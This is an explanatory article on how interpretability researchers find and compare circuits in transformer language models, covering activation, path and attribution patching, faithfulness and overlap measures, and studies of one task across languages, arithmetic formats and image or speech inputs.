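# Same task, different circuits: how language models handle one task across languages and input modalities

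## Circuits in transformers and how researchers find them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a sequence of text continues. Most current models handle many languages, and many also accept pictures or recorded speech, so one model can be given the same task in several forms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour, study whether the model does the task the same way each time.

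In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested verb tense in Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba that handles both English and Chinese. They gave it sentences like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which it should continue with "walked", and word-for-word Chinese versions. The Chinese verb keeps one form throughout, so the right continuation is the verb that has already appeared. The two sentences mean the same thing, but English seems to require an extra step.

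A counting task can also be given as text or as an image. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked models to count the bananas in a list of words ("car flower banana" and so on) and in a picture of such objects. A correct "three" in both cases is no evidence that the model computed it the same way, which researchers can only determine by examining the model's internal computations.

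### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a running sum, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus the output of all the layers so far.

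Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information from the residual stream at earlier positions to the residual stream at a later one. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each MLP neuron computes a number from the residual stream at that position and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

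A circuit is the small set of these components that accounts for most of a model's performance on one task. Researchers define a component differently. Nikankin and colleagues count the same head or neuron at different token positions as separate components, while others ignore position or look only at the last token.

### Activation patching on a minimal pair

The basic tool for finding a circuit is activation patching, which copies a value from one run of the model into another. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used it to study how Gemma 2B, a small Google model, makes a verb agree with its subject. They used minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ only in the detail that changes the right answer. One such pair might be "The executive that embarrassed the manager" (followed by "has") and "The executives that embarrassed the manager"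 (followed by "have").

The experiment takes three runs. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the singular prompt and stores the output of every component. The logit difference, which is the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have", should be positive in this run. In the corrupted run, the model gets the plural prompt and the logit difference is negative. The patched run uses the plural prompt again, but the researcher replaces one value, such as the output of a single attention head at the last token, with the value stored from the clean run. The model then computes all later steps using the replacement. If the logit difference moves back towards its clean level, that head's output carries information about whether the subject is singular.

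*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, expresses the effect as a share:

share restored = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

For example, if the logit difference (LD) is +3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +1 after the patch, the patch has restored 3 of the 5 points, or 60%. Repeating this for every component shows where the information is. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the information at the subject noun in the early layers. An attention layer well past the middle of the network then moved it to the last token, and one head in that layer had a larger effect than any other.

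*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) and Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) both recommend logit difference as the measure. A component that raises "has" and "have" equally doesn't affect it, because the increases cancel in the subtraction. Logit difference also registers partial effects, whereas accuracy changes only when one verb overtakes the other. However, a corrupted run gives the wrong answer a high score, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that score and look like a success. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately.

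Patching can only locate the parts of a model that respond to differences between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching in values from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that represent the language, but may miss those that recall the fact. Similarly, the "executive" pair can be used to find components that track number, but not those that establish that a verb should come next. An English circuit and a Spanish circuit are therefore comparable only if the two sets of prompt pairs vary the same thing.

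Patching clean values into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted values into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If a later component needs signals from both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone disrupts it. If either signal is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone does not disrupt it. Real models contain this second kind of arrangement. When researchers disable certain heads, backup heads that were previously idle partly replace them, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. Disabling one component at a time therefore underestimates the importance of a component that has a backup.

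### Path patching

Patching a head alters everything downstream that reads from it, so the result shows that the head matters but not how. Head A might affect the answer only through head B, or it might affect the answer directly while B reads from A and only strengthens or weakens the effect. Path patching distinguishes these cases, which ordinary patching cannot, by sending the substituted value to a single receiving component while all the others still receive the original. A researcher can then work backwards from the logits, finding first the heads that affect them directly, then the heads that feed those, until the whole circuit has been identified.

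Zhang, Yu and colleagues used path patching for much of their comparison of English and Chinese. They note that the resulting circuit depends heavily on how the minimal pairs are built, and that a pair cannot always be built. The Chinese sentences have no contrast like the English "walk" and "walked", so the researchers could run path patching for tense only in English. For both languages they also used information flow routes, a method that measures how much each head contributes to the residual stream and needs no contrasting prompt. They report that this method tends to return larger circuits with more general-purpose components. A difference found between two languages may therefore be partly due to the method available for each.

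### Scoring hundreds of thousands of components

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards, has 1,200 attention heads and 307,200 MLP neurons. Testing each neuron separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take about 30 million runs for one pair of prompts.

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes running the model forward once on each prompt, then backward once to compute gradients. A component's gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes when the component's value changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the gap between the component's clean and corrupted values estimates the effect of patching it. The same three passes provide estimates for every component. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000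 times faster than patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

The estimate treats the model as linear, which it is not. Nanda found that it works decently for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and poorly for an entire residual stream. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of cases in which the approximation fails and can miss components that matter. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that if the gradient is near zero where it is measured, the component scores close to zero, even if replacing its value with the one from the other prompt would change the answer.

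Their remedy is to measure the gradient at several points on the way from one prompt to the other and take the average, a technique called integrated gradients. Words cannot be blended, but their vectors can, so the model runs on mixtures of the two inputs. In the form that Nikankin and colleagues use, a component's score is

score = | (a′ − a) × (1/k) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) |

Here a is the component's value on the original prompt and a′ is its value on the contrasting prompt. Each gᵢ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that component when the model's input is e′ + (i/k)(e − e′), where e and e′ are the token vectors of the two prompts. The score multiplies the change in the component's value by the average sensitivity of the logit difference to that component across these inputs. The vertical bars drop the sign, so a component that strongly reduces support for the right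 answer also ranks high. Five steps (k = 5) are usually enough, and the computation required does not grow with the number of components.

Hanna and colleagues tried the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small, scoring the 32,491 connections between the model's components. The circuits it found reproduced the model's behaviour as well as or better than those found with a single gradient, though circuits from real activation patching sometimes beat both. Researchers can use the scores to list candidate connections quickly, but they then need to test the list separately.

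### Testing a circuit by removing everything else

The test relies on ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value. The crudest version sets the value to zero, but zero may lie well outside the component's normal range, so the model can break even when the component is irrelevant to the task. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average value over many prompts, or its value on the contrasting prompt.

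To test a circuit, the researcher leaves its components alone and ablates all the others. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that survives:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

In this formula, m is the logit difference when only the circuit is working, b is the difference for the intact model, and b′ is the difference when every component is ablated. With the invented numbers from before, b is +3 and b′ is −2, so a circuit that reaches +2 by itself has a faithfulness of 4/5, or 80%.

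The usual threshold for faithfulness is 80%. Nikankin and colleagues build circuits from more and more of the top-scoring components and keep the smallest one with a faithfulness above 80%. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to text and audio, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The threshold is a convention, and Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85%.

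With a fixed pass mark, circuit size varies widely. Nikankin and colleagues found circuits ranging from 1% of all components, for written arithmetic in one model, to 20%, for counting objects in pictures in two other models. Cho and colleagues needed 20% of the components in one speech model and 10% in another. A fifth of a network is not small, and two circuits of that size will share many components by chance, so any measure of overlap has to correct for this.

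A circuit that passes the test is also not necessarily the only one or the smallest. Up to a fifth of the performance may come from components outside it. Some heads consistently make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can score well while missing many of the helpful components. Heimersheim and Nanda called this an unsolved problem in 2024.

The dependence on prompt pairs also remains a concern. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, point to evidence that different contrasting prompts for the same task can yield systematically different circuits. Instead of contrasting prompts, their method uses many paraphrases of the same prompt, collecting gradients over them and keeping the directions the paraphrases share. On twelve tasks it performed about as well as attribution patching or better, but the two models tested have well under a billion parameters,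 making them far smaller than the models that take images or speech.

### How images and speech enter a language model

Comparing a word list with a picture makes sense only if the same network processes both, as it does in a vision-language model (VLM). In the three VLMs in the banana experiment, an image encoder, which is a separate network trained beforehand, cuts the picture into patches and turns them into a sequence of vectors. An adapter, if the model has one, projects those vectors into the space that the language model uses for its token vectors. The language model, called the decoder in this role, then receives the vectors of the picture and the written question as one sequence and processes them with the same heads and neurons. Speech models work similarly, with an audio encoder at the front.

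The encoder may already have done part of the task, and how much varies by model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested how well text could be decoded from the internal states of two speech models. In Qwen2-Audio the score was already about 0.50 where speech enters the language model, whereas in Ultravox it started at 0.03 and rose to 0.20 over the layers. Qwen2-Audio's encoder does much of the transcribing, while Ultravox spreads that work over the whole model. A search for circuits among the decoder's components therefore misses most of this work in Qwen2-Audio but finds it in Ultravox.

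### Features and attribution graphs

Heads and neurons are convenient units to study because they are already parts of the architecture, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore train a second, sparse network on the model's activations. It represents each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural subject" or "text in French", and researchers can patch or ablate them much as they would heads.

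An attribution graph is a circuit diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its links estimate how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The graph's accuracy depends on how well the sparse network reproduces the original model's activations. Researchers usually check the main links by changing a feature in the original model and observing the output.

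### Three possible answers

Researchers using these tools can find three possible answers to the question about "walked" and the bananas, and the answer may differ between stages of a model's processing of a single prompt.

The model may use the same components for both languages. In that case, the heads and neurons that matter for the English sentence also matter for the Chinese one, and disabling them worsens the model's performance on both.

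A model may handle a task in two languages or modalities with different components that do the same job. The two circuits would then share few components, but one could replace the other with little loss. Patching scores for two separate circuits cannot reveal this, because they show which components do the work but not whether two components do equivalent work.

Or the computations themselves may differ. In English, the model has to turn "walk" into "walked", a step the Chinese sentence doesn't require. A list gives the model one word per banana, while a picture gives it a grid of patches, where one banana may cover several patches and two bananas may share one. The model could therefore use different procedures to count the words and the pictured bananas, even if it gets the same number.

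## What makes two tasks, or two circuits, the same

Before researchers can say that a model uses "the same circuit" for two versions of a task, they have to decide which prompts count as versions of one task and how to measure whether two circuits are alike. Researchers who choose differently can get different results even when the models work in the same way.

### When two prompts pose the same task

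Researchers usually treat two prompts as the same task if they ask the same question about the same material and have the same correct answer. This criterion doesn't cover the work between input and output, which can differ, as with the Chinese verb that never changes its form. It also differs when Nikankin and colleagues ask models which country a landmark is in. The text version names the landmark, but the image version shows a photograph, so the model has to recognise the landmark before it can recall anything about it. Their arithmetic images are closer to the text version because each shows a sum such as "56 + 14" on a white background, and the only extra step is reading it.

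The number of tokens changes too. An image takes up more token positions than the matching text, which makes a circuit larger when each position counts separately. In the work of Nikankin and colleagues, image circuits contain 15% of all components on average, and text circuits 7%. Writing a number in words has a similar but smaller effect. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) uses Llama 3 models because they represent every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. "44" is therefore one token, while the Italian "quarantaquattro" is probably several, which the model must first combine.

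Changing a task's format may change its difficulty most of all. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

Such gaps make circuits hard to compare, because the usual score measures how much a component supports the right answer. If the model is mostly wrong, the search finds components that would favour the right answer, not those that produce the answer the model gives. De Varda and colleagues therefore scored components by their effect on the model's own answers, right or wrong. Naganna and colleagues instead searched only with problems that the model had solved. But with the first method, a difference between the Italian circuit and the digit circuit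 may be due to the language or to the model's failures. The second method excludes the problems on which the formats differ most.

### Location, role and use

Two circuits can be the same in three senses. The first is location, meaning that the same components matter in both. For example, a particular attention head might rank high for both English and Spanish prompts. A researcher can check this by comparing the two circuits' lists of components ranked by importance.

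Two circuits have the same role if their components do the same job, even if the components differ. For example, one head might carry the subject's number to the last token in English, and a different head might do so in Spanish. To establish a component's role, a researcher has to find out what it responds to and what it adds to the residual stream. Whether two roles count as the same also depends on how broadly the researcher describes the job. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes a head in Llama-3.2-3B that belongs to the circuits of six tasks. At the last token, 34% of its attention goes to the digits when the task is addition, and 47% goes to the names when the task is to work out who received a gift. The head has different roles in these two tasks if its job is described as reading digits in one and names in the other, but the same role if its job is described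 as picking out the tokens that matter for the problem.

Two circuits are functionally interchangeable if one can do the other's task with little loss. Nikankin and colleagues test this part by part. They divide each circuit into the components at the data positions (the picture or word list), the query positions (the question) and the generation position (the last token). To test the query part, they replace the text circuit's query components with the image circuit's, keep its data and generation components, ablate everything else and measure faithfulness on text prompts. They then do the reverse on image prompts and average the results. On their scale, 0 is the faithfulness with equally many random components in the swapped part, and 1 is the faithfulness of the original circuit. The test changes only which components are left unablated and moves no activations between prompts.

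Two circuits can be interchangeable even when they are in different parts of the model. At the query positions, the text and image circuits share few components (12% on the normalised measure described below), yet swapping them reduces performance only slightly. Nikankin and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that the model contains several sets of components that can do the same task.

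A simpler test takes a whole circuit found on one set of prompts and measures its faithfulness on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used this test widely and also found a way that high faithfulness can mislead. They first searched for separate circuits for addition and for a memory task in which the model reads which object is in each box and then names the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, which is worse than ablating everything, and the box circuit reached only 0.12 on addition. They then ran the search on an even mixture of the two tasks' prompts. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the specialised circuits. Of its connections, 28% were in both specialised circuits,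 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, which the faithfulness scores did not reveal.

The same could happen with languages. A circuit found on a mixture of English and Chinese prompts might be faithful in both languages because it contains an English mechanism and a Chinese one. So researchers need to find a circuit for each language separately before comparing them.

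### Overlap, chance and correlation

The standard measure of shared location is overlap, also known as intersection over union or the Jaccard index. For circuits A and B,

overlap = (components in both A and B) / (components in A or B or both)

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

In a hypothetical model with 1,000 components, the circuit for the English version of a task has 70 components, the circuit for the Chinese version has 150, and the two share 40. Together they contain 70 + 150 − 40 = 180 different components, so the overlap is 40/180, or about 0.22.

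Some of this is luck. If someone drew 70 and 150 components at random, the two sets would share 70 × 150 / 1,000 = 10.5 on average. They would contain 209.5 different components between them, for an overlap of about 0.05. Normalised overlap corrects for this:

normalised overlap = (overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

In the example, this is (0.22 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 0.18. A value of 0 means that the circuits overlap no more than random circuits of the same sizes would.

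The correction matters more for large circuits. Two random circuits of 400 components each in the same model would share 160, for an overlap of 0.25. This is higher than the 0.22 in the example, even though the two circuits are unrelated.

Unequal circuit sizes cause a different problem, which normalising does not solve. Even if all 70 English components were also in the Chinese circuit, the overlap would be only 70/150, or 0.47. In the example, 57% of the English circuit lies inside the Chinese one, but only 27% of the Chinese circuit lies inside the English one. If the Chinese version needs everything the English version needs and more, a single symmetrical number does not show this.

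Overlap also depends on a cutoff. A component just above the line counts fully and one just below it counts for nothing. Correlation avoids this by using the importance scores themselves. If head i has the score xᵢ on one version of the task and yᵢ on the other, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all heads, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation, r, between heads' scores on the two versions of a task is 1 if the scores rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers have used it to compare English and Chinese circuits. But most heads score close to zero on any one task, so a single head with a very high score on both versions can push r towards 1 even if the other heads' scores don't match. Spearman correlation replaces the scores with their ranks, which removes the extreme head's influence. However,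 it gives the order of hundreds of irrelevant heads as much weight as the order of the few that matter.

A good correlation between two methods' scores doesn't guarantee a high overlap between their circuits. Li and Subramani searched for circuits with two methods on the same tasks and models. One was attribution patching with integrated gradients, and the other was relevance patching, which changes how gradients pass backwards through the network. In the two Llama models, the rank correlation between the methods' scores was between 0.39 and 0.61, but their circuits overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45.

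### How much overlap to expect within one language

An overlap of 0.4 between an English and a Spanish circuit may be no lower than the overlap between two English circuits for slightly different versions of one task. Rai and colleagues provide the figures needed to check this.

The study used four tasks, all in English or symbols: finding the recipient of a gift, the box task, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. Each task had several variants that kept the rule for the right answer but changed one other thing. For example, the gift sentences had two or three people, were active or passive, and used names such as "Mary" or labels such as "Person X". The 32 variants gave 136 usable pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each circuit consisted of the top 5% of all connections between the model's components.

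The average overlap between variants, calculated separately for each kind of change in each model, ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 0.026, so the variants share a great deal. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts of one variant into halves and searched each half separately, the two circuits overlapped by only 0.58. The task was the same in both halves, so the shortfall from 1 comes from differences between their prompts. Overlap between languages should be compared with a ceiling like this one, though 0.58 may be slightly too low for circuits found with the full set of prompts.

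Overlap was a poor predictor of whether two circuits were interchangeable. In 43 of the 136 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs this held in only one direction, and in 7 it held in neither. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way, so overlap doesn't distinguish the first two groups.

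The box task has an example of one-way transfer. The prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first box and the circuit for questions about the eighth overlap by 0.41. On questions about the eighth box, the eighth-box circuit has a faithfulness of 0.93 and the first-box circuit only 0.27. On questions about the first box, the eighth-box circuit has a faithfulness of 1.22 and the first-box circuit 0.80. (Faithfulness exceeds 1 if the circuit separates the right and wrong answers more strongly than the full model does.) The eighth-box circuit may contain everything the first-box questions need plus something extra, or the two mechanisms may be different but share some parts.

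Two pairs of circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have almost the same overlap but differ in how well each circuit works on the other's prompts. The circuits for addition in digits and in English words overlap by 0.35, among the lowest figures in the study, yet each works on the other's prompts, with faithfulness of 0.90 and 1.00. The circuits for gift sentences with names and with lettered persons overlap by 0.38, but each scores 10 to 14 percentage points lower on the other's prompts than the circuit made for those prompts. This loss is modest but well above the 3 points that Rai and colleagues attribute to the choice of test prompts.

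### Counting heads, blocks or neurons

The figures also depend on which units the researcher counts. Li and Subramani measured this by searching for circuits at two levels of detail, using the same five models and six tasks. At the coarse level, the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, between 234 and 1,188 per model. At the fine level, they were single MLP neurons, between about 229,000 and 350,000 per model. The tasks included addition, true-or-false logic, the gift sentences and school science questions. The circuit for a task contained the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of that task's prompts.

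The circuits of different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average at the coarse level, but never by more than 0.19 at the fine level, except between two sets of science questions from the same collection. Addition and true-or-false logic can therefore appear to share most of their circuits or almost none, depending on the unit used to compare them.

Ablation gave the same contrast. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than disabling another task's circuit, by only 0.7 percentage points at the coarse level but by 29.4 points at the neuron level. However, neuron circuits hardly describe the task as a whole. On a typical prompt, 88.6% of the important coarse units belonged to the task's circuit, but only 3.9% of the important neurons did. Most of the neurons that matter for one addition problem do not matter for the next. Circuits made of features, which Li and Subramani tried in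 Gemma 2 2B, behaved much like neuron circuits.

MLP blocks explain much of the overlap at the coarse level, because each block does many things and nearly every task needs most of the blocks. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B has 26 blocks and 208 heads. A prompt's circuit in this model contains 24 units, almost all of them blocks. If all 24 were blocks, any two circuits would share at least 22, giving an overlap of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks were. Normalising against random circuits would lower this only to about 0.84, because random circuits would consist mostly of heads and overlap by about 0.05. A more useful baseline is the overlap with an unrelated task. If the English and Spanish circuits for verb agreement overlap by 0.6, but the English circuits for agreement and addition do too, the 0.6 is not evidence that the two languages share anything specific to agreement.

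Here are the main baselines from the two studies:

| Circuits compared | Units counted | Overlap | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random sets | Connections | 0.026 | Rai and colleagues |
| Same variant, separate halves of the prompts | Connections | 0.58 | Rai and colleagues |
| Variants of one task | Connections | 0.30 to 0.66 | Rai and colleagues |
| Different tasks | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | Li and Subramani |
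| Different tasks, apart from the two science sets | MLP neurons | at most 0.19 | Li and Subramani |
| Same task, two search methods | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.23 | Li and Subramani |
| Same task, two search methods | MLP neurons | 0.16 | Li and Subramani |

Percentages from studies that use different units therefore cannot be compared. Nikankin and colleagues report that text and image versions of a task share 18% of their components on average, counting heads and single neurons at fixed positions. That figure comes from a very large number of small units, while the 0.56 for different tasks comes from a few hundred large ones. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that addition has more in common with science questions than counting words has with counting pictured objects. Comparisons are safe within a study that keeps the units, the circuit size and the search method fixed.

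### Arithmetic in digits, words and code

Arithmetic is a hard test for any definition of sameness. "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two" require the same calculation and differ only in written form. If a model used different circuits for these two prompts, finding different circuits for English and Chinese grammar would be less surprising.

De Varda and colleagues tested 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 additions and subtractions with two or three terms, each in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The minimal pairs differed in the sign, as in "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". For each format, they used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token and treated the top-scoring 1% as the circuit.

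The English circuit overlapped with the digit circuit by 0.145 on average, the Spanish by 0.078 and the Italian by 0.069. All three are well above the overlap of about 0.005 expected between two random circuits of this size. The models also did better in the formats with more overlap. Across the 13 models, those with more overlap between the English and digit circuits tended to solve more of the English problems (r = 0.75). The link was weaker for Spanish (0.58) and not statistically significant for Italian (0.47).

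These averages have the weakness described earlier. Most of the Spanish and Italian answers were wrong, so the low overlap could result from failure rather than from the format. The results for individual problems are more informative because they compare solved and unsolved problems within one format. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues measured how much the model relied on the digit circuit by adding up the scores of the circuit's neurons. Reliance was higher on solved problems, and its correlation with success was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with medians between 0.29 and 0.38.

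How much a model uses the shared circuit predicts failure better than success. A model that barely used the digit circuit on a problem written in words almost always got the answer wrong, while one that used it heavily was more likely to be right but could still fail for other reasons. Low accuracy on problems in words probably explains part of this asymmetry, since predicting failure for every Italian problem would usually be correct.

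Attribution scores are estimates, so de Varda and colleagues also ran activation patching, copying the values of the digit-circuit neurons from the original problem into the run with the sign flipped. The model more often solved the problems on which the patch had a larger effect. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much larger than for random neurons.

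In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers balanced the samples so that 80% of the answers were correct in every format. A circuit found in any of the four formats, not only digits, predicted success in all the others, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. But a digit circuit found only on digit problems that the model got wrong predicted almost nothing. Success seems to depend on whether the model uses a circuit that works, whichever format it was found in.

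The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success about as well as the circuit did in English, explaining 11.9% of the variation against 11.0% for the circuit. In Spanish it explained nearly four times as much as the circuit. The circuit still added information in all three languages. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they measured which neurons the formats share and not what those neurons compute.

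Naganna and colleagues compared how three Llama 3 models handle the four arithmetic operations when problems are written in symbols, as word problems or as Python code. Using only problems the model had solved, they ranked the MLP neurons at the last token with attribution patching, then retested the top candidates with activation patching. They restricted the search to later layers, around the depth at which a simple classifier can first read the answer from the residual stream. In each model, that depth was the same for all three formats.

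The overlap between the three formats was highest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell in larger sets, so the most important neurons were the most widely shared. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more of them. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. All these tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact.

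Naganna and colleagues tested problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed run at the last token. Copying activations from code or word problems into symbolic sums corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

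The experiment only partly supports that conclusion. The model has largely worked out the answer by the later layers of a successful run, so the patch may simply copy that answer into the failed run. A comparison with random neurons cannot rule this out. A donor problem with different numbers would be a better check. If the model then gave the donor's answer, the neurons would be carrying a result rather than repairing a calculation. Naganna and colleagues include such donors in their design, but their argument rests on the comparison with random neurons. The experiment does establish that the last stage is interchangeable in use, because neurons with activations from code can produce the right answer to a symbolic sum.

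Something earlier must still have gone wrong in the failed run, and the components involved could differ between formats. Naganna and colleagues cite previous work on the attention heads that bring the numbers to the last token. The set of heads that did this for direct arithmetic was not enough for word problems or code.

They also checked whether the shared neurons keep their role. Earlier research had found that arithmetic neurons follow simple rules of thumb, such as responding when the result lies in a certain range or has a certain remainder. A neuron gets a label for each rule its activity matches closely enough. In Llama-3-8B, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, with the lowest share for multiplication (20.1%) and the highest for addition (53.9%). Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between a neuron's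 labels in any two formats. A small change in activity can add or remove a label, so the 30.6% probably understates how stable the roles are. Even so, a neuron that matters for arithmetic in all three formats doesn't always do quite the same thing in each.

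## Grammar that two languages share

Two early studies, both from 2024, tested whether a model uses one circuit for the same grammar in two languages. Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the past-tense comparison, gave models English and Chinese sentences about who receives a gift. Ferrando and Costa-jussà gave them English and Spanish sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject. Each task seems to require the same steps in both languages, so a model could use the same components for both languages. The models in both studies are small by today's standards.

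### How GPT-2 finds the indirect object

The gift task is known as indirect object identification. For example, given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small, an English model, does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They used path patching, with contrasting prompts in which three unrelated names replaced the original ones. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads and carries out a simple algorithm: find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

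The circuit first detects the repetition at the second "Susan". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "Susan" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. A previous token head has already marked the word after the first "Susan" (here "and") as following that name, and the induction heads attend to that marked word. Either way, the residual stream at the second "Susan" now encodes that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.

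S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) carry this signal to the last token, "to". There it changes the queries of the next heads in the circuit, so they attend less to both occurrences of "Susan". Wang and colleagues separated the signal into the identity of the repeated name and its position in the sentence, and found that both had an effect but position mattered more.

Name mover heads then produce the answer by attending from the last token to the names and copying the name they attend to into the output. On average, 59% of their attention goes to the right name. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the representations of names directly through each head's output weights. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

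Negative name mover heads also attend to names, but they lower the names' scores and so work against the right answer. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

The circuit on its own reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference, but it is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some for which the gap was nearly as large as the original logit difference. They also didn't analyze the MLPs, although GPT-2 small can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled.

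### English and Chinese in one model

Zhang and colleagues used BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. They wrote prompts from fifteen templates, translated the templates and names into Chinese with ChatGPT, and had native speakers check the translations. BLOOM ranked the correct name above the incorrect one in 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones. The correct name was its top prediction overall in 96% and 93% of prompts, respectively. Unlike the Italian sums, these prompts therefore allow a comparison between two working circuits.

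The first comparison used information flow routes on 50 prompts in each language. For every head, Zhang and colleagues counted how often its contribution to the residual stream exceeded a fixed threshold. The correlation between the English and Chinese counts was 0.72. As a control, they compared the English gift sentences with English past-tense sentences and found a correlation of 0.48. Head activity in BLOOM was therefore more similar between English and Chinese on the same task than between the two English tasks.

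They then used path patching to find the circuit in each language and repeated the checks that Wang and colleagues had used to identify each type of head. For example, a duplicate token head should attend to earlier copies of a token even in a string of random tokens. BLOOM had the same types of head as GPT-2 small, and most individual heads had the same role in English and Chinese.

The 0.72 is hard to interpret because there was only one control task. The past-tense sentences contain no names and no choice between two people, so they were likely to involve different heads anyway. A more similar English task might have scored as high as the Chinese one. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found heavy overlap between two English tasks in GPT-2 medium. They compared the gift task with one in which the prompt lists three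 objects with their colours and the model has to name the colour of one of them. The two tasks have little to do with each other, but 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same in both. Adjusting four heads to behave as they do in the gift task raised the model's accuracy on colours from 49.6% to 93.7%.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that many of the heads shared by their two English tasks were also active on the Chinese gift sentences, and suggested that these heads may be useful for almost any task. They did not report the correlation between two separate sets of English prompts, which would have served as a ceiling, or the English circuit's faithfulness on Chinese prompts.

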